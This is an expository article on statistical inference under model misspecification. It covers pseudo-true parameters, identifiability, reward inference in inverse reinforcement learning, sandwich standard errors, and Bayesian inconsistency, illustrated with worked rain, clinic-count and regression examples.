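# Model misspecification: inference when the true process lies outside the hypothesis class

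## What it means for the truth to lie outside the hypothesis class

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, called its *hypothesis class*. Fitting the model means finding the member of this class, or the weighting of its members, that best accounts for the data. The learning problem is *realizable* if some member equals the process that generated the data, and the model is *misspecified* if none does. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model $p(\cdot;\theta)$ with parameter $\theta\in\Theta$ as correctly specified for data $y$ if there is a $\theta^*\in\Theta$ such that $y\sim p(\cdot;\theta^*)$, and as misspecified otherwise.

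Much of learning theory assumes realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true process. Real models almost never satisfy this assumption, so it matters which hypothesis a learner ends up with when the class excludes the truth, and whether anyone would notice.

In a hypothetical town, rain falls on 90% of days in the wet half of the year and on 30% of days in the dry half, each day independently of the others. A forecaster records dates and rain, then fits a model with a single number $p$, the chance of rain on any day. The hypothesis class contains infinitely many hypotheses, one for every $p$ between 0 and 1, but all of them are wrong because the chance of rain depends on the season. A model with two numbers, one per season, would include the true process, making the problem realizable. Whether the single-number model is misspecified also depends on the data. If the forecaster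 discarded the dates and drew days at random, $p=0.6$ would describe the draws exactly.

A Bayesian starts with a probability for every hypothesis (the *prior*) and revises it as evidence arrives (the *posterior*). Realizability then means that the prior gives the true process a nonzero probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth". It also gives a reason to expect the property to fail. When an agent is part of its environment, a complete model of the environment must include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent itself.

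The statistician George Box's well-known remark from 1976 that all models are wrong is true but not much help on its own, because some errors matter a great deal and others hardly at all. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith drew a finer distinction in 1994, summarised in *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019). A problem is *M-closed* if the true process is on the analyst's list of models. It is *M-complete* if the true process is not on the list but the analyst has a fuller model in mind, and uses the list because it is easier to compute with or explain. It is *M-open* if the true process is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down. A forecaster who knows about the seasons but publishes one number anyway is in the M-complete case. A forecaster who suspects that the weather is more complicated than any model on the list, but can't say how, is in the M-open case, as are most people who study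 human behaviour.

### Log-loss and the nearest wrong answer

If every hypothesis is wrong, a learner needs some way to rank them. The usual measure is *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of a 60% chance of rain has a loss of $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ on a rainy day and $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$ on a dry one. Yao recommends log-loss partly because, under regularity conditions, it is the only score that both depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred and gives no forecast a better expected score than the true distribution.

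The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the expected extra log-loss from predicting with a distribution $Q$ when $P$ is true:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. In the wet season, a forecaster who gives the correct 90% has an average log-loss of 0.325, and one who gives 60% has an average of 0.551. The difference, 0.226, is the KL divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. If the true chance of rain were 60% and the forecast 90%, the divergence would be 0.311.

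The *pseudo-true parameter* is the parameter whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true process. Writing $G$ for that process,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(G\,\|\,p(\cdot;\theta)\big).$$

For the one-number rain model, the pseudo-true parameter is $p=0.6$, where the divergence averaged over the year is 0.205, compared with 0.225 at $p=0.5$ and 0.228 at $p=0.7$. Under suitable conditions, the estimate approaches this value as the record grows. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that the fitting procedure estimates the pseudo-true parameter, whatever the analyst intended to estimate.

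The pseudo-true value may not be the one people need. A farmer planning for the wet season needs the figure 90%, and 60% is not an approximation of it. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study the gap between true and pseudo-true values for economic quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, which stay well defined even when the model used to estimate them is wrong. They point out that treating the pseudo-true value as the true one amounts to assuming that the model's error is the smallest consistent with the data. The error could be larger, because the data set only a lower bound on it.

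### What more data cures

People often run misspecification together with two other problems, and the confusion is costly because the remedies differ.

One is having too little data. Suppose the forecaster studies only the wet season, so that the one-number model is correct. Ten days of records give an estimate of the 90% figure with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. A thousand days bring it under one point. More of the same data solves this problem, though the amount needed can be large. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which examines models of choice under uncertainty, stresses that a parameter can be recoverable in principle and still be hard to estimate precisely at realistic sample sizes. In its simulations, doubling the number of choices about uncertain prospects cut the error in one such parameter by 27%. Replacing the added choices with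 an equal number of a different kind made no clear difference, so the estimate needed more data rather than a different kind of data.

Now suppose that the forecaster relies on a rain gauge that registers a rainy day only with some unknown probability $d$. The record shows rain on 54% of days. That fits a 90% chance of rain and a gauge that works 60% of the time, and it fits a 60% chance of rain and a gauge that works 90% of the time equally well. The model here is correct and the record can be as long as anyone likes, but only the product $pd$ affects it. The chance of rain is not *identifiable*: unlimited data from a correct model would not determine it. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the general condition. Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, $r(s)$ the distribution of data that it produces, and $\tau(s)$ the quantity wanted. The quantity is identified if

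$$r(s_1)=r(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \tau(s_1)=\tau(s_2)$$

for every pair of states. Where the condition fails, no larger sample from the same source and no amount of computing power will help. A different kind of data might, for instance a week of checking the gauge by eye.

Failing that, an analyst can report a range. The gauge record establishes that the chance of rain is at least 54%. The economist Charles Manski has argued for this practice, known as partial identification, for decades. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) observes that identification is often a bigger obstacle than sample size, yet many researchers still prefer an exact figure that rests on an assumption they cannot defend.

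Misspecification differs from both. The forecaster who uses one number for the whole year has plenty of data, and the data uniquely determine the answer, 60%, which is wrong for every day of the year. Each further year of records makes the forecaster surer of it. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not. Correcting the problem takes a better hypothesis class or a method that depends less on the class.

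### Inferring what someone wants

Forecasters can observe rain directly, but researchers can't directly observe what people want, so one field of machine learning is devoted to inferring it from people's behavior.

In the standard description, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of such inference, use the example of a car. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function describes how the car moves. A *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition to represent what the agent wants. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 three steps away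 counts as 7.29 now. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total of its rewards, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the policy, or a sample of the actions it produced, and looks for the reward function. To do that it needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. IRL then runs the rule backwards. In Bayesian form,

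$$P(R\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R),$$

and the behavioural model supplies the last factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that most IRL algorithms use one of three.

All three start from the value of an action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The *optimal* model assumes that the agent never takes an inferior action:

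$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\ \text{ only if }\ a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a').$$

People make mistakes, so the *Boltzmann-rational* model lets better actions be merely more likely:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The constant $\beta>0$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If coffee is worth 2 to a customer and tea 1, an optimal customer always buys coffee. A Boltzmann-rational customer buys it 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 95% of the time with $\beta=3$.

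The *maximum causal entropy* model puts the randomness into the goal. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice of action is, and $\alpha>0$ sets its weight. The policy that solves this has the Boltzmann form, with $1/\alpha$ for $\beta$ and a "soft" value for $Q^*$:

$$Q^S_\alpha(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^S_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

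The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models agree on a single choice with nothing after it. They can differ when later choices matter, because the soft value used in the second model is higher when more options remain open. Suppose one road leads to a single café worth 1, another leads to two cafés worth 1 each, and nothing follows the visit. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=\alpha=1$, a Boltzmann-rational traveller takes the two roads equally often, while a maximum causal entropy traveller takes the second about 65% of the time. Skalse and Abate defend the maximum causal entropy model roughly on the grounds that a person of limited ability has reason to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin.

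The inferred reward depends on the choice of behavioural model. Suppose the records show a customer buying coffee on 73% of visits and tea on the rest. Under the optimal model, the two drinks must be worth the same, since the customer buys both. Under the Boltzmann model, coffee is worth 1 unit more than tea if $\beta=1$ and a third of a unit more if $\beta=3$. The rewards are also non-identifiable, because values of 12 and 11 would produce the same purchases as 2 and 1. Steinhardt and Evans warn that such identification problems are related to misspecification but distinct from it. Even a correct behavioural model leaves several rewards that fit the data equally well, but an incorrect one can rule out the true reward.

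### Why a reward is more exposed than a prediction

A reward function is *latent*, meaning it appears in the model but not in any record of behaviour. Rain and purchases are *observed*, so data can reveal a model's errors about them, while an error about the reward function may never come to light.

The one-number forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain throughout the wet season, but it rains on 90% of days, so anyone who compares the forecasts with the record can see that they are wrong. With the gauge, the readings can't reveal the error. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the gauge is perfect will estimate the chance of rain at 54% when it is really 90%, but will still forecast future gauge readings as well as anyone could, so no reading will ever contradict the assumption. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) distinguishes these two situations. A model is *statistically*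 misspecified if the distribution of the data lies outside what the model allows, which enough data can reveal. It is *econometrically* misspecified if the pair formed by the data distribution and the quantity of interest lies outside the model. Statistical misspecification implies econometric misspecification, but the reverse does not hold, so a model can pass every test against the data and still be wrong about the quantity of interest.

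A misspecified model can predict choices well and still infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the coffee is next to the till, and the customer slightly prefers tea but picks up coffee 73% of the time out of habit. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for habit, so it infers that the customer values coffee more. It predicts the next thousand purchases accurately but has the preference backwards. This does no harm if the only aim is to imitate the customer, and Skalse and Abate make the same point about IRL used for imitation. But the inference fails if the aim is to serve customers the drink they prefer, and nothing in the purchase records shows the error.

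Bayesian theory also guarantees more about prediction than about latent variables when no hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $\pi(h)$, a Bayesian who averages over all hypotheses gives any sequence of evidence $e$ at least the probability $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. The Bayesian's total log-loss can therefore exceed that of $h$ by at most $-\log\pi(h)$, which is about 6.9 for a prior of one in a thousand, however long the sequence runs. This bound holds even if every hypothesis is false. *Embedded Agency* uses it to explain why a Bayesian can predict respectably without realizability. Among the problems the essay lists are that estimates of latent variables can be wrong and that the posterior can fail to settle down.

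Choosing the model that predicts best may even lead a learner to infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could reach 100%, but a small mistake about how the task leads to the goal may bring its accuracy below 99%, and a learner that ranks models by accuracy will then discard it.

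They raise an objection themselves. Real behaviour is richer than the toy case, and a person working towards a goal does the boring task in a particular way, so a model that includes the goal should predict the details better. That might be true, but they recall that researchers had similar hopes for grammar-based language models. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet older models that treated text as a chain of words predicted the next word better.

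## Maximum likelihood with the wrong family

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, picks the parameter that gives the observed data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest total log-loss. The classical results about it assume realizability. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, the econometrician Halbert White (1982) asked whether, without that assumption, the estimate still converges, whether its limit means anything, whether its scatter around that limit is still normal, and whether the data can reveal that the model is wrong. White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first studying convergence, independently of each other. In 1967, Huber gave very general conditions under which the estimate converges even when the model is wrong.

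### Where the estimate settles

Take $n$ independent observations from the true process $G$, with density $g$. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of any fixed parameter approaches its expected value:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(x_i;\theta)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}_G\big[\log p(X;\theta)\big].$$

The KL divergence contains the same quantity:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(G\,\|\,p(\cdot;\theta)\big)=\mathbb{E}_G\big[\log g(X)\big]-\mathbb{E}_G\big[\log p(X;\theta)\big].$$

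Only the last term depends on $\theta$, so the parameter that maximizes the expected log-likelihood also minimizes the KL divergence. This is the pseudo-true parameter $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The result holds even if the minimum divergence is greater than zero.

Even if the average log-likelihood converges at every $\theta$, its peak may not converge, because at any sample size some parameters might still be far from their limits. Proofs close this gap by showing that the whole curve converges together. Shalizi, reviewing a monograph by White (1994), notes its emphasis on these "uniform" laws of large numbers. The best parameter must also be unique, since otherwise the estimate can keep jumping between tied parameters indefinitely.

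### How widely the estimate scatters

The scatter around $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ takes a few more lines, which Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, sets out for a single parameter. Let $s(x;\theta)$ be the derivative of $\log p(x;\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$, known as the *score*, and let $s'$ be the derivative of the score. The log-likelihood is flat at its peak, so the scores at the estimate $\hat\theta$ sum to zero. Approximating that sum by a straight line around $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ gives

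$$0\approx\sum_i s(x_i;\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})+(\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})\sum_i s'(x_i;\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}),$$

and therefore

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})\approx\frac{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i s(x_i;\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})}{-\tfrac1n\sum_i s'(x_i;\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})}.$$

The expected log-likelihood is flat at $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so each score in the numerator has mean zero there. By the central limit theorem the numerator is roughly normal, with variance $J=\mathrm{Var}_G(s)$. The denominator settles on $H=-\mathbb{E}_G[s']$, the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at its peak. Dividing by $H$ divides the variance by $H^2$, so

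$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})\ \longrightarrow\ \mathrm{Normal}\big(0,\;H^{-1}JH^{-1}\big).$$

With several parameters, $H$ and $J$ are matrices and the formula has the same form. Statisticians call it the *sandwich* because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. An analyst can estimate both matrices with sample averages, without knowing $G$.

Textbooks usually give $H^{-1}$ alone. The reason is that every density integrates to one, whatever the parameter. Differentiating $\int p(x;\theta)\,dx=1$ once and then again gives

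$$\int s\,p\,dx=0,\qquad\int\big(s'+s^2\big)\,p\,dx=0.$$

The average of $s^2$ therefore equals minus the average of $s'$, provided that both averages are taken under $p(\cdot;\theta)$. If $G$ is $p(\cdot;\theta_{\mathrm{KL}})$, these two quantities are $J$ and $H$, so $J=H$ and the sandwich reduces to $H^{-1}$. If $G$ is any other distribution, the identity doesn't apply to averages under $G$, so $J$ and $H$ needn't be equal, though they can be by coincidence.

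### Counts that vary too much

Suppose a clinic counts its emergency calls on 100 days. Calls come at an average rate of 1.17 per day on half of all days and 6.83 per day on the other half, and nobody records which kind of day it was. Within each kind of day the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. Over all days the mean is 4 and the variance is 12. An analyst who doesn't know about the two kinds of day fits a single Poisson distribution with rate $\lambda$. This model is wrong because the variance of a Poisson distribution always equals its mean.

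The score is $x/\lambda-1$. It averages to zero when $\lambda$ equals the mean count, so the pseudo-true rate is 4 and the analyst gets the mean right. For the scatter,

$$H=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{\lambda^2}=\frac{4}{16}=\frac14,\qquad J=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\lambda^2}=\frac{12}{16}=\frac34.$$

The textbook variance is $H^{-1}=4$. The sandwich variance is $4\times\frac34\times4=12$, which is the actual variance of a count. With 100 days of data, the standard error is 0.20 by the textbook formula and 0.35 by the sandwich formula.

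A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook interval extends 0.39 either side of the estimate, which is only 1.13 true standard errors, so it contains the true mean about 74% of the time. With 10,000 days, the interval and the scatter of the estimates are both a tenth as wide, so coverage stays at 74%. The sandwich interval extends 0.68 either side and brings coverage back to roughly 95%. A Bayesian posterior has the same fault as the textbook interval because its spread also follows $H^{-1}$, as Jewson explains. If the counts had followed a different non-Poisson distribution, with mean 4 and variance 4, $J$ would have equalled $H$ and the textbook interval would have had coverage of about 95%.

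The fitted model estimates the mean correctly, but it can be wrong about other quantities. Suppose the clinic wants to know how often a day passes with no calls. The fitted model gives a probability of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, while the true figure is 15.5%. Using the sandwich standard error for this estimate gives an interval from about 0.6% to 3.1%. The interval accurately describes how the estimate varies around 1.8%, but it is no use to the clinic because it excludes the true value. White notes that, in general, the estimate has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be correct for the quantity of interest. In a later monograph, White (1994) works out conditions under which it is correct.

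### A line through a curve

In the clinic example, the pseudo-true parameter depends only on the clinic. In regression, which predicts an output $Y$ from an input $X$, it also depends on which inputs are in the data.

Suppose $Y=X^2$ exactly and an analyst fits a straight line with normal errors of constant variance. Maximum likelihood is then least squares, and the best slope is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. For $X$ uniform on $[0,1]$, the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[X^3]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]=\frac14-\frac12\cdot\frac13=\frac1{12}$. The variance is also $\frac1{12}$, so the slope is 1. If $X$ were uniform on a different range, the best line would be different.

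| Inputs uniform on | Best line | Its prediction at $x=2$ (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $[0,1]$ | $x-\frac16$ | 1.83 |
| $[0,2]$ | $2x-\frac23$ | 3.33 |
| $[-1,1]$ | $\frac13$ | 0.33 |

Three researchers studying the same relationship, with the same model and unlimited data, would report slopes of 1, 2 and 0, and might well conclude that the relationship differs between their populations. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) suggest that this may be one reason why studies combined in a meta-analysis disagree. With a single input, someone would probably notice that its range differs between studies. With many inputs, the difference may lie in how the inputs combine, which can be impossible to detect.

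If the true relationship is a line, every input range gives the same best-fitting line. Textbook regression therefore treats the inputs as fixed numbers and ignores where they came from, which *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls perilous under misspecification. Buja and colleagues prove that the best line can change with the input distribution if and only if the average output is a nonlinear function of the inputs. The companion paper, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends this idea to all types of regression by defining a model as misspecified when the quantity it estimates depends on the input distribution. Similarly, when language models are trained on human comparisons, the fitted reward can depend on how often each pair of answers appeared.

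A line's good fit over a narrow range is weak evidence that the line fits elsewhere. On an interval of width $w$, the best line through $X^2$ has a root-mean-square error of about $0.075\,w^2$. This error falls from 0.075 at width 1 to 0.00075 at width 0.1, where ordinary measurement noise would hide it.

The curve also makes the estimate vary from sample to sample, even with no noise in $Y$, because different samples of inputs fall on different parts of the curve and produce different lines. With 100 inputs drawn at random from $[0,1]$, the slope has a standard error of about 0.032. The textbook formula, which treats the misfit as random noise of constant size, gives 0.026, so a nominal 95% interval covers the pseudo-true slope about 88% of the time. The sandwich estimator gets the standard error right. White showed in 1980 that it handles curvature if the analyst treats the inputs as random,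 a point Buja and colleagues stress because statisticians know the estimator mainly as a correction for noise whose size varies with the input.

The size of the correction varies widely in practice. Buja and colleagues relate the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts to six features of each tract. For the percentage of industrial property, the sandwich standard error is 1.84 times the textbook one. The estimate is 2.8 textbook standard errors above zero, which most researchers would report as a finding, but only 1.5 sandwich standard errors above zero. For median income, the sandwich error is 0.58 times the textbook one. In theory the ratio can be arbitrarily large or small. Buja and colleagues expect the textbook error to be too small more often than too large, because curves tend to depart furthest from the line at the extremes of the inputs, where each observation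 most influences the slope.

### Testing for misspecification

Since a correct model makes $H$ and $J$ equal, an analyst can estimate both and check whether they differ by more than chance allows. This is the *information matrix test*, one of several that White derives. In the clinic example, the test amounts to comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. For 100 counts from a Poisson distribution, the ratio of variance to mean typically differs from 1 by about 0.14, so a ratio of 3 leaves no doubt that the Poisson model is wrong.

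Buja and colleagues propose a version of the test that checks one regression slope at a time. They compute the squared ratio of the two standard errors, then shuffle the squared residuals against the squared inputs thousands of times to find the range of ratios expected by chance. In the Los Angeles data, only the percentage of industrial property fails, and only narrowly, with a ratio of 3.29 when 95% of the shuffled ratios fall between 0.32 and 3.22. The percentage of commercial property passes with a ratio of 2.05, though its estimate is 2.7 standard errors above zero by the usual formula and less than 1.9 by the sandwich. A slope may pass only because the sample is too small to detect a difference that still changes the conclusion.

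These tests can detect only errors that separate $H$ from $J$, so counts with equal mean and variance would pass whatever their distribution.

Analysts naturally respond to a failed test by adding terms to the model until the leftover errors look right. Buja and colleagues warn that this can invalidate the later confidence intervals in unpredictable ways, because the analyst used the same data to choose the model. They also cite a 1996 result by Enno Mammen that in models with many inputs, the leftover errors tend to resemble whatever distribution the model assumes, regardless of the true one, which makes the check weaker as models get more complicated.

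### Accurate error bars for an unwanted parameter

The statistician David Freedman thought that the sandwich estimator was often of little use. In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006), he argues that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the sandwich adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance estimate, but the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. He asks why applied researchers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

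The clinic example partly supports each side. The Poisson model is badly wrong, with a variance off by a factor of three, but its estimate of the mean is correct and the sandwich makes the interval usable. Freedman's dilemma leaves out this common case. But Freedman is right when the clinic asks about days without calls, because the model's estimate is then bad and the corrected interval only makes it look credible.

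Buja and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a parameter defined by the best approximation isn't intrinsically wrong, but does need an interpretation. Flaws in a model can go unnoticed, or an analyst can accept them for the sake of a simple description. They interpret a regression slope as a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of data points, where each pair's weight is proportional to the squared distance between its inputs. This average exactly equals the least-squares slope, whether or not the relationship is linear.

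For $Y=X^2$, the slope between inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $x+x'$. The weighted average of these slopes is 1 on $[0,1]$. On $[-1,1]$ it is 0 because the positive and negative slopes cancel, and Buja and colleagues concede that such a relationship has no overall direction for a line to describe. They expect the interpretation to remain controversial. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) also responds to Freedman, and acknowledges at the start that the meaning of the coefficients is "rather unclear" when the true relationship is a curve.

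The reply works for someone who wants to summarise the population that the data came from, but it is much less useful for predicting what will happen elsewhere. Moving $x$ from 1 to 2 raises $Y$ by 3, and none of the slopes 1, 2 and 0 gives that answer. People who infer preferences from behaviour usually want a reward function that still holds when the person faces new choices, and an average over the recorded choices may not do so.

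The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a third position in a blog post, *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017). The whole argument seems pointless to him, and he would rather model the unequal variances directly where they matter to the question. For the clinic, that could mean using a negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for extra variation. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, it puts the chance of a day without calls at 11%. That is much closer to the true 15.5% than the Poisson's 1.8%, but it is still too low because the larger family doesn't contain the true process either.

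Even where the pseudo-true parameter is the right target, the sandwich estimator needs a large sample and is less precise than the textbook formula when the model is correct. It is also very sensitive to extreme observations, because it depends on fourth powers of the data where the textbook formula depends on squares. Buja and colleagues regard this conflict between robustness to misspecification and robustness to extreme observations as unsolved.

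### When the model chooses its own data

If the fitted model depends on where the data came from, a learner that picks its own data can make the fit worse. In *active learning*, an algorithm uses the current model to choose the next measurement. The Bayesian version usually picks the input with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that such methods use the model both to choose the data and to learn from them, so a wrong model causes errors at both stages.

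One of their test cases has the true curve $y=1+2x-0.5x^2$ plus noise. The learner fits a straight line, which they judge on inputs spread evenly over $[-4,4]$. The best line for these inputs is $2x-1.67$, with a mean squared error of 5.7. If the true relationship were a line, measuring at the two ends of the range would estimate it accurately with the fewest measurements, so the information criterion selects the ends. But the line through the curve at $-4$ and $4$ is $2x-7$, whose mean squared error is 34, six times that of the best line. More measurements at the ends would only bring the fit closer to this line.

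Tang and colleagues split the error of any fitted predictor into parts. Let $f^\star$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best predictor in the hypothesis class and $\hat f$ the fitted one, with expectations over the inputs that the learner will face in use. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f^\star)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^\star)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^\star)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

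The term $\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^\star)^2]$ is the error due to the wrong class, which no choice of data can change. The term $\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]$ measures how far the learned predictor is from the best available one. The product term is positive when the two errors reinforce each other, which Tang and colleagues call *amplification*, and negative when they partly cancel.

They also prove an upper bound on the total error, building on a 2024 result by Philip Amortila and colleagues. The bound multiplies the squared misspecification by the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If a region's share of the training data is a tenth of its share of the inputs in use, this ratio is at least ten. The bound covers a finite hypothesis class and a learner that minimises training error, whereas their experiments use Bayesian learners, so it suggests what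 to expect in those experiments but doesn't guarantee it.

Their remedy scores each possible measurement on three things: how informative it is, how much it makes the training data resemble the inputs in use, and whether it is expected to reduce amplification. With a correct model, all the strategies they compared on the curve did about equally well. With wrong models, choosing measurements by the combined score gave the lowest error in each of three simulated problems: fitting the curve, locating the sources of a signal, and tracking a drug in the bloodstream. In the signal and drug problems, this strategy's training data resembled the inputs in use *less* than any other strategy's did, so a closer match between the two can't fully explain its lower error.

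It is less clear whether reduced amplification is the explanation. When the learner fits a line by least squares, the product term is exactly zero, because the errors of the best line are uncorrelated with every other line. Any gain on the curve must therefore have come from fitting a line closer to the best one. To find measurements that reduce amplification, the method looks for large gaps between the current predictor and an estimate of the best one. A large gap can't guarantee the right direction, although Tang and colleagues state a theorem that a large enough one does. If the truth is 0 and the best prediction is 1, then predictions of 7 and $-5$ are equally far from the best one, but only the error of the first adds to the misspecification.

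The score also requires the learner to know in advance which inputs it will face, and someone has to set its weights by hand. In a harder version of the curve problem, where the true curve had a cubic term and the weight on resemblance was low, the new method did worse than picking measurements at random.

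## A Bayesian regression that gets worse with more data

When a model is wrong, maximum likelihood converges to the pseudo-true parameter, and statisticians generally expected Bayesian inference to do the same. In 1966, Robert Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior does concentrate on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the result to infinite-dimensional models in 2006. In 2012 they showed that in large samples the posterior is roughly normal and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but has the textbook variance instead of the sandwich variance. A 95% *credible interval*, meaning one with 95% posterior probability, may therefore contain the pseudo-true value much less than 95% of the time. Wu and Martin (2020) point out in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian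 inference* that the coverage can be arbitrarily far below the stated level.

A Bayesian can become sure of a wrong answer even in a very simple problem. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider a coin and only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more about 37% of the time, and the Bayesian then favours one hypothesis by at least a million to one.

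If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% hypothesis is the better of the two and eventually wins. But after 50 tosses it still fails to lead about 10% of the time, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 80%. Misspecification only delays the right answer when there are two hypotheses, but when there are a great many, one of the bad ones is much more likely to lead by luck.

### Half of the data exactly right

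Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) describe an ordinary regression in which Bayesian inference goes badly wrong. Each data point starts with the toss of a fair coin. On heads, the input $x$ is drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and the output $y$ is normal noise around zero with variance $\sigma_0^2$. On tails, $x$ and $y$ are both exactly zero. The Bayesian fits polynomials of degree up to 50, with a prior that favours low degrees, and assumes that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every input. Only this variance assumption is wrong, and the correct curve, a flat line at zero, is in the hypothesis class.

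The flat line also belongs to the best member of the class. For a curve with mean squared error $R$, the expected log-loss is

$$\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

For any fixed $\sigma^2$, the flat line minimizes this because it has the smallest squared error. The best $\sigma^2$ then equals $R$. The squared error of the flat line averages $\sigma_0^2$ on half the points and zero on the other half, so the pseudo-true variance is $\sigma_0^2/2$. A Bayesian who found this member would have the right curve and a correct estimate of the average squared error.

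The posterior moves to more and more complex polynomials as the data accumulate. In the main version of the experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the powers of $x$ with 50 separate inputs, of which only four affected the output, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The 2014 paper reports that, up to about 100 observations, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions was around three times the lowest achievable. The posterior was also overconfident, implying a smaller prediction error than the actual one. After that, the posterior slowly recovered, though this took longer with 100 candidate inputs.

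When the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian inference did very well with either 50 or 100 inputs. So the easy points, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "in-liers", cause the failure even though they lie exactly on the correct curve. Changing the prior mostly didn't help. One standard prior worked when half the points were easy but failed when the share was somewhat higher. Cross-validation and two common criteria for choosing a model, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems with these data.

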